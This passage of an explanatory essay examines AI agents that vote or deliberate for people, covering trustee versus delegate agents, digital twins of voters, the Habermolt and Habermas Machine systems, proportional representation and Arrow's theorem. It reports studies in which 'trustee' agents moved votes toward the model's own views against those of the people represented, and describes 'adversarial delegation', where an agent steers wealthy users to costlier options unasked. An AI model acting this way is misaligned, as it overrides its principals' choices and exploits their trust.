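for "yes" and for "no", and votes for the option with the higher score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the short term counts.

In the insulation example, suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and gives "no" 60 and 50. The total for "yes" is 80 − 50α and the total for "no" is 50 + 10α. These are equal when α is 0.5, so the agent votes yes when α is lower and no when it is higher.

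Carla could choose α herself, but the agent's vote depends just as much on the four scores, which come from the model. If the model scored "no" at 40 in the short term instead of 60, the agent would vote yes for any α below 0.75. Setting α to 1 would not make the agent a delegate either, because it would then vote for whichever option the model scores highest for Carla in the short term, and that may not be the option she wants.

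To see what difference the role makes, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and asked four models to vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they used either the formula above or a variant that divides the next 30 years into six periods and multiplies the utility in each by α⁰, α¹, α² and so on. In the variant, a high α favours the long term, the opposite of its effect in the formula above. The published percentages are averages across both methods.

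Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of each policy, without mentioning any voter. The table gives the share of votes that matched this view on issues where experts have no clear consensus.

| Model | As a delegate | As a trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |

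Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19% to nearly 62% among imaginary Republicans, but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. The shifts were also larger for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes. Such a trustee would often vote against a Republican it represented on matters where no expert could say that person was wrong.

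On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustees generally moved votes towards the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording of the question.

This may not count in favour of trustees, because every model's own view already matched the experts on these issues. Votes therefore moved towards the model's own view on both kinds of issue, and the results might look much the same if the trustees had paid less attention to the voter and more to their own opinion. That helps the voter when the model is right, but the voter can't easily tell when it is.

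Since the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served their interests. The models are also old, and newer ones may answer differently. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users if an agent will depart from their expressed preferences. Carla's agent could go further and tell her before the meeting that the insulation would probably save her money, then vote as she decides. She would have the benefit of its judgement and still make the decision herself.

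### Learning what a person wants

Even a delegate needs to know what its principal would choose, and people find this hard to explain. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They gave the choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent given the choices matched 74% of the person's later decisions, compared with 71% for the agent given the instructions.

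The difference is small, but two past choices were as useful as a person's written instructions. Instructions written by an AI system did about as well as the full set of choices, so words can describe such preferences. About a quarter of people did better with instructions, but when participants had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the better one no more often than chance. Choosing between lotteries is simpler than voting on a budget, where an agent has to deal with subjects the person it represents may never have thought about.

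A model built to reproduce what one person would say or choose is often called a digital twin. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested digital twins of voters with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and used them to predict those of the other half.

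The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models usually did better than a simple rule which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and conservatives always prefer the other candidate's. But all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for people without degrees, even after training on equal numbers from each group.

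The models predicted a new person's choices only from general facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two people who gave the same answers would therefore get the same twin, however much they disagreed about particular policies. An agent with 76.7% accuracy would also get about 23% of choices wrong, and its principal would not know which ones.

The same models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A random sample of 5% of the participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were, and adding the models' predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total, which is useful for an opinion poll, but a person whose twin votes the wrong way is still misrepresented.

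*Generative AI voting* (2026) used AI models to simulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that the models voted much less consistently on complex ballots than in simple majority elections. An agent that can predict whether Carla would accept the laundry room may be less reliable at ranking ten designs for it as she would.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where agents take part in discussions on behalf of real people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), who built the site, describe how it works in *HABERMOLT*. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views in a text file. At intervals set by the user, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges its notes are good enough. It then writes an opinion and ranks proposed consensus statements. The user doesn't have to be present, or even know that the discussion is taking place.

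Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each discussion, using a measure of similarity on which 1 means that two texts are practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote unaided, from their notes, had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, had a similarity of 0.747, so the similarity probably did not come from using a single model.

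Agents with longer notes about their users wrote opinions that were slightly more like the others (correlation 0.15). Users with long notes may have had more in common, but the result does not support the idea that an agent will represent someone better if it just collects more information about them.

These figures do not directly show that the unaided opinions were wrong. Opinions may be similar because the users agree, and Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect measure of how faithfully an agent represents its user. They also had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, compared with 766 unaided ones, and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. The most likely explanation is still that agents fill the gaps in their notes with whatever the language model tends to produce on the subject, which is worrying.

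Interviews have their own problem, because the questions affect the answers. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a parent who leans towards a social media ban for children under 15 when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent chooses the question, so it can shape the opinion it is supposed to record.

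### What people tell their own agents

An agent's gaps can also come from what its principal decides not to mention. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to tell their agents. On average, an agent asks for

w × the person's preference + (1 − w) × the model's assumption about people in general

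where w is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the person reveals more. The group decision is the average of what the two agents ask for. Revealing more takes time and effort, so each person weighs that cost against getting a better decision.

Suppose Ana wants the heating in a shared room at 23 degrees, Ben wants it at 19, and the model assumes everyone wants 21. If neither says anything, the heating stays at 21. If Ana explains enough to bring w to 0.5, her agent asks for 22 and the average rises to 21.5, which gives Ben more reason to explain his own preference. But if Ben wanted 24 and explained himself almost completely, the average would be close to 22.5 even if Ana said nothing, and she might not bother. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, people who disagree reveal more to their agents, while people on the same side rely on each other.

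If a model assumes that people want 21 degrees, someone who does want that never has to say so. The more a person differs from the model's assumption, the harder they must work to get an agent to represent them. A complete explanation would take too long, so some of the assumption always remains. This is consistent with how similar the opinions on Habermolt are, although nobody has tested the connection.

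In this model, people may tell their agents little, but they never lie to them. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when people would benefit from misleading their own agents. For example, suppose Ana wants a second-hand bicycle that is worth 100 euros to her. The seller takes sealed bids, the highest bidder pays what they bid, and the only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100 euros. Ana's agent bids whatever she says the bicycle is worth. If she says 100, she will win but gain nothing, because she pays the full value. If she says 50, she has an even chance of winning and gaining 50 euros, so she gains 25 euros on average.

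Ana gains by lying because her agent responds badly to the truth. Dube expresses this as

W = U(best action the agent would take for any report) − U(action it takes for an honest report)

where U is the principal's expected gain. W is the most she can gain by lying, which is 25 euros here. If the agent halved her figure before bidding, she could tell it the truth and W would be zero. W would also be zero with the original agent if the winner paid the rival's bid, as in some auctions, since bidding her full value would then be best. In general, honesty is a person's best policy exactly when the agent already does the best it could do for them under any report.

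This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows what designers need to check. An agent can be poor at its task and still give its principal no reason to lie. For example, an agent that ignores everything its principal says has a W of zero. The result assumes that people know how their agent reacts to different reports, and few people know this about a language model. It describes people's incentives and does not show how often they mislead their agents.

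When agents take part in a collective decision, making them loyal may only change who lies to whom. Under the rules for group consent, residents can sometimes gain by exaggerating their objections. If an agent simply passes on what its resident reports, the resident has a reason to mislead it. A fully loyal agent removes that reason, because it will mislead the other residents on its resident's behalf. Somebody has to decide whether representing a person includes exaggerating their objections.

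People may also withhold information because an agent could use it against them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) calls it "adversarial delegation" when an agent recommends more expensive options to people it takes to be wealthy, without being asked to. Carla's agent needs to know about her finances to argue well for lower charges, but it could also use that knowledge to sell her a more expensive insurance policy.

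### Votes that shareholders never cast

Many people own shares through investment funds, whose managers usually vote at company meetings on their behalf. Some funds now let investors choose between a few ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a trial by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their views and votes on every proposal.

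If investor i has put sᵢ into the fund, their share of the vote is vᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ. A language model estimates the probability pᵢ that they would support a proposal, and the investors' estimated support is Σ vᵢpᵢ. The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the side with more support.

The proposal allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can change the result. Suppose a fund has two investors, one who owns 60% and has a 45% chance of supporting a measure, and another who owns 40% and has a 90% chance. Estimated support is 63% without rounding but 40% with it, because the larger investor then counts as a no. The 45% means that the model is unsure what this investor thinks, not that the investor is nearly half in favour, so it would make more sense to ask them. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on real votes, though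 Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest checking predictions against investors' actual votes before relying on the predictions.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Low and Duys accept that predicting someone's preference is a long way from having a mandate to act on it. Even if the fund's model predicted every investor's vote correctly, that would not entitle it to vote for them, just as a neighbour who could always guess how Carla would vote would not be entitled to fill in her ballot paper. Carla's agent has a mandate because she sent it to the meeting, and only for the matters she sent it to deal with.

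Accurate prediction matters more when somebody already has the authority to decide. A fund manager may vote for investors whether or not they express a view, so good predictions could help the manager vote as the investors would wish. The low take-up of Vanguard's trial supports this use, since most investors would otherwise have no influence. It is much weaker support for giving everyone a personal AI representative by default, because people who ignored an invitation to choose a voting policy have not appointed an agent to choose for them.

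People must also be able to hold a representative to account. Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest sending investors each vote with the reasons for it, and letting them correct the agent's picture of their views. They note that the law is unclear about who is responsible when an AI vote misrepresents a shareholder. The reasons may not help much, since a language model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A correction made after the company's meeting can affect only later votes.

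Habermolt gives users more power to correct their agents, as they can change an opinion at any time and the site recalculates the result. But of the 91 users with site-hosted agents who had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Each week, a language model compares the agent's actions with its notes and picks the action most likely to misrepresent the user, which the site then e-mails to them. This check can't reveal a mistake in the notes themselves. Correcting the notes doesn't change the agent's earlier opinions in other discussions, so the more active an agent has been, the more its user has to correct by hand.

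Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check an agent when nothing important depends on the discussion, so the 83 users who made no revisions were not necessarily satisfied. They warn that if people never return to correct their agents, the agents will end up representing the company that built the language model.

Carla has more reason to check, because the result will affect her bills. Her agent could send her its intended vote the day before the meeting and ask about anything they have not discussed. If she is too ill to answer, abstaining could let the terrace go ahead, because under the disapproval veto core the three residents in group B cannot block it without her. If she has already told the agent that she doesn't want the terrace, it should report her objection and ask the residents to wait a few days before signing a contract, so that she can correct the agent if her views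 have changed.

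## Representing the different views in a population

Even if Carla's agent represents her views perfectly, the group's decision may give her nothing, and the same can happen to a much larger minority. Suppose the ten residents can afford five small purchases this year. Six of them approve only of items for the garden, and four approve only of items for the children's playroom. Each garden item gets six approvals and each playroom item gets four. If the agent buying for the group chooses the items with the most approvals, all five purchases will be for the garden, and the other four residents will have helped to pay for things that none of them wanted.

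A compromise can't help them, because no item is on both lists. If the residents were agreeing on a statement instead, a skilled writer could probably find one that all ten would accept, such as "the building should be pleasant for everyone". But that statement wouldn't show that the residents disagree, or what the four want. The veto rules for group consent let a minority block options, while proportionality gives each group a share of the result that matches its share of the population.

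### Five purchases for ten people

Haris Aziz and other voting theorists stated a minimal version of this idea in 2017 and called it justified representation. Suppose n people choose k options. A group of at least n/k people is large enough to deserve one of them. A selection satisfies justified representation if, in every such group whose members all approve of the same option, at least one member approves of something selected. With ten residents and five purchases, n/k is 2. Buying everything from list A fails, because the four residents agree on every item on list B and get none of them.

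The axiom is weak, since buying a single item from list B would satisfy it even though four residents are enough to deserve two. A stronger version, extended justified representation, requires any group of at least ℓ × n/k people who agree on ℓ options to include someone who approves of at least ℓ of the selected ones. The four residents are then entitled to two items and the six to three, so only a split of three and two satisfies this version.

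Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, finds that split. For each possible selection, it counts the first purchase a resident approves of as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. It then adds up the scores of all residents and picks the selection with the highest total.

| From list A | From list B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 13.7 |
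| 4 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 16.3 |

Starting from three garden items and two playroom items, swapping a playroom item for a fourth garden item takes 1/2 from each of the four residents, or 2 in total, and gives 1/4 to each of the six, or 1.5 in total. The sum of these shrinking fractions grows roughly like a logarithm, so the rule is closely related to the product of utilities. Aziz and his co-authors proved that the rule always satisfies the extended axiom, but it treats every purchase as equal, so a bench counts as much as a greenhouse.

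### Letting a language model write the options

Voting rules need a list of options, but the statement that best captures what a group thinks may be one that nobody has written yet. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a language model write candidate statements and use voting theory to choose a slate of them. Their method puts two kinds of query to the model:

- A discriminative query asks how highly person i would rate statement α.
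- A generative query asks for the statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in a group. If r is 20, the model looks for a statement that some 20 members of the group would all rate as highly as possible.

Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements. The process uses a model to find a statement that suits 20 of them, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, sets those people aside, and repeats with the remaining 80. If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the people, and there is no group of 20 or more who would all rate another statement at or above some level θ but all rate their assigned statements below θ.

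The proof considers the first member of such a group to be set aside. At that moment the whole group was still waiting, so there was a statement that at least 20 of the people waiting would rate at θ or higher. The model would therefore have found a statement that all 20 people it served in that round would rate at θ or higher. This member was one of them, so they can't have ended up below θ. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those the model never produced.

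A generative query has to fit everyone's opinions into the model's input, which has a limited length. Fish and colleagues prove that, with 100 people and five statements, queries that each cover 16 people can't guarantee representation, no matter how many queries the process makes. Querying random samples of people works if opinions have enough structure. The required sample size then doesn't grow with the population, but it does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements, so sampling helps mainly with very large populations.

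### Testing the two queries

For the current version of the paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy in August 2024 and used GPT-4o to answer the queries. Its predictions of participants' ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering program to form the groups and GPT-4o only to write statements for them.

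The process produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these and five more statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the answers. For each set of five, Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. The statements from their process represented 84 people "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the single-step statements.

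An advantage of six people in 100 is small for a method that is so much more complicated. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members when they tested their own slate and nine when they tested the simple one, while a group would need 20 members to violate proportionality. The simple slate may well have been proportional too, although the method that produced it didn't guarantee this.

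Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, work out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels, and the statements it writes can fall δ levels short of the best statement and attract only a fraction γ of its supporters. Ignoring errors about length, a group is then guaranteed representation only if it is 1/γ times the normal size, and its members may still end up 2β + δ levels worse off than they would be with another statement. For example, if the normal size is 20, β is 1, δ is 0 and γ is 0.8, a group needs 25 members, who could still all be two levels worse off than necessary. The paper also proves that no method can reduce this worst-case loss of 2β + δ. Since β limits the error of every prediction, it must be larger than the average error, which was already close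 to one level in the abortion survey. In simulations with artificial opinions, the process did much better than the worst case.

Their program, PROSE, limits the slate's total number of words, so a long statement needs more supporters than a short one. Boehmer and colleagues tried it on patients' reviews of two kinds of drug and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, of the statement assigned to each person.

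| Opinions | PROSE | One statement per cluster of similar opinions | GPT-4o, after reading the opinions | GPT-4o, told only the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all scores equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle scores | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

GPT-4o estimated these ratings, and no patient or resident gave any. It used a different, more expensive prompt than the one inside PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' predictions correlate only weakly, which they take as a sign that the test is independent. The weak correlation is also a reason to doubt both prompts, since they are supposed to predict the same people's opinions.

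### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for a single statement a whole group can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to select the winning statements. The participants rank the winning statements, criticise the top one, and then rank revised versions.

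In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a member of their own group whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they wrote shorter statements (105 words against the machine's 126). Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

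Deliberation also changed people's minds. In the first main group of participants, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the change may come from having a mediator rather than from the AI.

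Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight minorities received by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, minorities made up 29% of the people and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But a text can be at the right point on this line and still leave out the minority's reasons. The majority also gained supporters more often (in 29 to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20 to 26%).

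The system uses the Schulze method, which always elects a statement that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. Six people who rank a one-sided statement first can therefore outvote the other four every time, so the voting rule did not produce the proportional weights. The minority does well only if the model drafts balanced statements and enough of the majority prefer them. Low and colleagues use the same method on Habermolt.

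In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original system had no mechanism to make its drafts represent the range of views, and that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more say. They also warn that seeking approval from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. To avoid this, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if six votes in ten are enough at each level, six people at six tables in six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000, could decide the final statement. The views of a minority of four at every table could be lost in the first round.

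A small test casts some doubt on the value of choosing from many drafts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small general-purpose model, and scored each statement by how well it fitted the worst-served participant. The score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50. It depends on how predictable the text is to a language model, and no participants judged the statements. The original system also had a model specially trained to predict people's rankings, which Tessler and colleagues found to be the part that mattered most.

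Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, the study measured agreement but left out trust, empathy and mutual respect between participants. Tessler and colleagues reply to the worry about consensus that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a good reply when the statement does describe the disagreement, but the ranking rewards statements people like whether or not they describe it.

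### One model for many users

A chatbot with millions of users faces a similar choice whenever someone asks about a disputed question. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to build AI systems that serve people with different values, without training the systems towards one average view. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims: presenting the range of reasonable views, matching the distribution of views in a population, and adapting to a particular user or perspective.

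A model that presents the range of views can use a slate like those above, but it has to decide how much space each view gets. Boehmer and colleagues describe a group in which nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would satisfy a basic version of justified representation, but a reader might conclude that the group is evenly split. Their stronger version gives nine tenths of the words to the majority's opinion. This suits a report on what people think better than an explanation of the arguments, because an unpopular view may take just as long to explain.

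A model that matches the distribution would recommend the terrace in 60% of its answers if 60% of people favoured it. The last column of the PROSE table shows the results of a similar test, in which GPT-4o had to reflect the population's opinions without seeing any. It did worst on three of the four datasets. On the obesity drug it did better than when it had read the reviews, so giving a model the opinions doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. An individual user also sees only one of the random answers and may take it for the model's considered advice.

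Adapting to the user avoids this, but only as far as the model can predict the user's views. Tessler and colleagues found that their small model, trained on participants' rankings, did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 2026 paper warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write standard English, whose assistant would then be adapted to somebody else. People also differ over how much adaptation they want. Boehmer and colleagues describe an earlier pilot with hundreds of participants that used five statements to represent Americans' views on personalised chatbots. Adaptation also doesn't help when people must share one outcome, such as a terrace on a shared roof, because the agent can't build it only for those who like it.

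Developers could also train several reward models instead of one. In 2025 Daniel Halpern and three co-authors proposed choosing the models so that, for every pair of answers, the share of models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who do. They called this pairwise calibration and proved that a small set of models can come close to it. In the building, the majorities are 60% for the terrace over each rival and 90% for the laundry room over lower charges. No single reward model could reproduce all of these majorities, but three can if each ranks the options as a different group does and they have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

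But other mixtures fit the same figures. One gives 50% of the weight to the order terrace, then laundry room, then lower charges; 10% to terrace, then lower charges, then laundry room; and 40% to laundry room, then lower charges, then terrace. This mixture matches all three percentages, so it is perfectly calibrated, yet none of its reward models puts lower charges first, as the resident in group C does. It leaves out her ranking and includes one that no resident holds. Developers could prevent this by recording which comparisons come from the same person.

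Good reward models would not solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the system trained on it does not. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) call proportionality "fragile" in systems that learn their own decision rules, and they list aggregating plural preferences among the field's open problems.

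### Which groups deserve a share

Justified representation doesn't need a list of groups. Any large enough set of people who agree on something counts, whatever their age, sex or religion. This spares the designer some difficult choices, but it can fail people who share a problem and disagree about the solution. Suppose two residents have trouble with the front steps, and one approves only of a ramp and the other only of a handrail. There are enough of them to qualify for one of five purchases, but they have no claim to either because they don't agree on one. If a claim requires at least two people, a person whose view nobody else shares has no claim.

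Other methods define representation differently. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that an opinion poll is representative if the people in it resemble the population. On Polis, a website where participants vote on each other's comments, a comment counts as representative if people who otherwise disagree support it. Polis would give a very different picture of the same ten residents than justified representation would, because it finds common ground while justified representation preserves the disagreements.

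None of these definitions depends on what a group wants. Suppose four residents approve only of measures that would keep tenants out of the shared garden. Justified representation entitles them to one of those measures, just as it entitled the other four to a playroom item. As with group consent, an agent acting on the result should first remove options that would violate somebody's rights. The four would keep their claim to a share of the remaining options. Leaving the four out of a report on the residents' opinions, however, would only make the report inaccurate.

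This works as long as people agree on which options violate rights. In the abortion survey, the five people with the strongest claim to a different statement wanted one calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. Many Americans would say that such a law denies women their rights, and those five would probably say that the rest of the slate denies the rights of the unborn. Five people were too few to claim one of the five statements, but 20 would have been enough. A designer who then removed their statement to protect rights would have taken a side on the question the survey was about. A chatbot that presents only "reasonable" views has the same problem, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

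### When the agent can do only one thing

The agent can divide five purchases between two groups, but it must either build the terrace or not. When there is only one option to choose, n/k equals the whole population, so justified representation protects only a unanimous group. The agent can therefore build the terrace for the six who want it without violating justified representation.

A lottery could give the terrace a 60% chance and the laundry room a 40% chance, in proportion to the size of each side. One side would still get nothing, and a lottery that gave every group its share would sometimes select a plan that nine in ten residents oppose. Revel and Pénigaud argue that summaries of a collective will should help people think about what they want, not bind them. An agent could follow this advice by showing the residents the full range of views before they decide. They might discover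 a plan that suits more of them, but if they don't, they will still need a rule for choosing.

Taking turns is fairer when similar decisions keep coming up. Suppose the residents choose one purchase a year from the same two lists, and the agent divides each person's vote by one more than the number of times their list has already won. List A wins the first year by 6 to 4. In the second year its six supporters count for only 3, so list B wins with 4, and in the third year list A wins by 3 to 2. The fourth year is a tie at 2 each, and whichever list loses it wins the fifth. After five years the residents have three purchases from list A and two from list B, the same as if they had bought them all at once. Taking turns is less fair for a decision like building a terrace, which will stand for decades, because a resident who loses that vote may have moved out before the next turn comes.

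## Principles that cannot all be satisfied together

A resident who loses the vote on the terrace can fairly ask why the agent counted votes at all, since other respectable rules would have chosen something else. Here are the choices that six of the rules described so far make for the same ten residents with the same tastes:

| Rule | What the agent has to know | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | Everyone's utilities, in comparable units | Roof terrace |
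| Pairwise majority | Everyone's ranking | Roof terrace |
| Largest product of utilities (Nash welfare) | Everyone's utilities, each with a meaningful zero | Laundry room |
| Borda count | Everyone's ranking | Laundry room |
| Highest minimum utility (maximin) | How well off the worst-off resident is under each option | Lower charges |
| Unanimous approval | Which options each resident accepts | Lower charges |

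Each option wins under two rules, so a designer who knew the residents' tastes could get any of the three by choosing the rule. More information about the residents would not settle which option should win, because pairwise majority and the Borda count use the same rankings and still disagree. Several theorems show that no single rule meets every reasonable demand.

### Arrow's five conditions

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 which rules can turn people's rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their standard form:

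| Condition | Requirement | What it means for the building's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings | It works whatever the residents turn out to want |
| Social ordering | The result ranks all options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle | It can always name a best option |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y | It never overrules all ten residents |
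| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If everyone ranks x against y the same way in two sets of reports, so does the result | It can compare the terrace with the laundry room without asking about lower charges |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others report | It doesn't simply obey one resident |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

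Pairwise majority fails only on social ordering, because it can produce cycles like the earlier one, in which every option loses to another. If the agent compares two options in such a cycle and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the order of the comparisons decides the result.

The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence. Suppose two residents in group A start to rank lower charges above the laundry room, while everyone's preference between the terrace and the laundry room stays the same. The laundry room's Borda score falls from 0.65 to 0.55, and the terrace now wins with 0.60.

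### Giving something up

A designer can drop the first condition if people's preferences have enough structure. Suppose the options lie along a line, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. With an even number, ties can make the ranking inconsistent, but adding a fixed extra vote fixes this. The ten residents' preferences have this form, with the laundry room between the terrace and lower charges, and majority voting ranks the three options consistently. The preferences in the cyclic example don't fit on any line, because each option is somebody's last choice.

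Discussion may help people see their options along a common line. Opinion polls taken before and after group discussion are consistent with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, but the question needs more research.

Instead of asking only for rankings, the agent could have each resident grade every option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, then rank the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But it relies on everyone meaning much the same thing by "good". If their standards could differ widely, the agent learns no more from grades than from rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

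Numerical utilities have a similar weakness. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another avoids the impossibility only if the agent can also compare those strengths between people. Even a shared scale leaves moral questions open. If the residents' utilities served as grades, the terrace would win with a median of 10, however little the other four residents got from it.

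Most familiar voting methods give up independence instead. The political theorist Gerry Mackie defends this by pointing out that the options Arrow's condition excludes are often relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, people's views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, could indicate how they compared Al Gore with George W. Bush. In the building, four residents would rather have lower charges than the terrace, which seems relevant to the choice between the terrace and the laundry room.

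Weakening the demand for a consistent ranking achieves less. Allan Gibbard proved that if the agent's ties need not be consistent with one another, the rules that meet the other conditions are all oligarchies, in which some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the agent from ranking an option above one they prefer. If the group consists of all ten residents, nobody has special power, but the agent treats all three options as tied because the residents do not all agree on how to rank any pair.

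### Rewarding honest reports

Under the Borda count, a resident can change the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the agent breaks ties in favour of the terrace. If one resident in group A falsely ranks the laundry room last, its score falls to 0.60, level with the terrace, and the terrace wins.

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule has this problem. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner, and have at least three options that can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite among those options, or open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in at least one situation, someone can get a result they strictly prefer by reporting a false ranking while everyone else's reports stay the same.

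An agent that must act on one of several plans can hardly avoid these conditions. Voting rules that can be manipulated are commonly defended on the grounds that people rarely know enough about other voters to manipulate them, and that working out how to do so can be very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that for some rules it is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. This defence is weaker when software votes for people. With three options, a resident's agent has only six strict rankings to try, although it still has to guess what the others will report.

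Some strategic voting is also harmless. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees distinguish supporting a compromise that the voter prefers to the likely winner from other ways of misrepresenting preferences. Designers could use this distinction to decide how far an agent should go for its principal. They might let Carla's agent support the laundry room to block the terrace, but forbid group A's agents from pretending that their residents hate the laundry room.

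Limiting the question can remove the incentive to lie. With two options, a false vote can only help the one the voter likes less. If the options lie on a line, the agent can choose the median of people's favourites. Suppose three residents want a shared room at 19, 21 and 23 degrees. The agent sets it to 21, and the resident who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 29. If the agent used the average, asking for 29 would get her 23.

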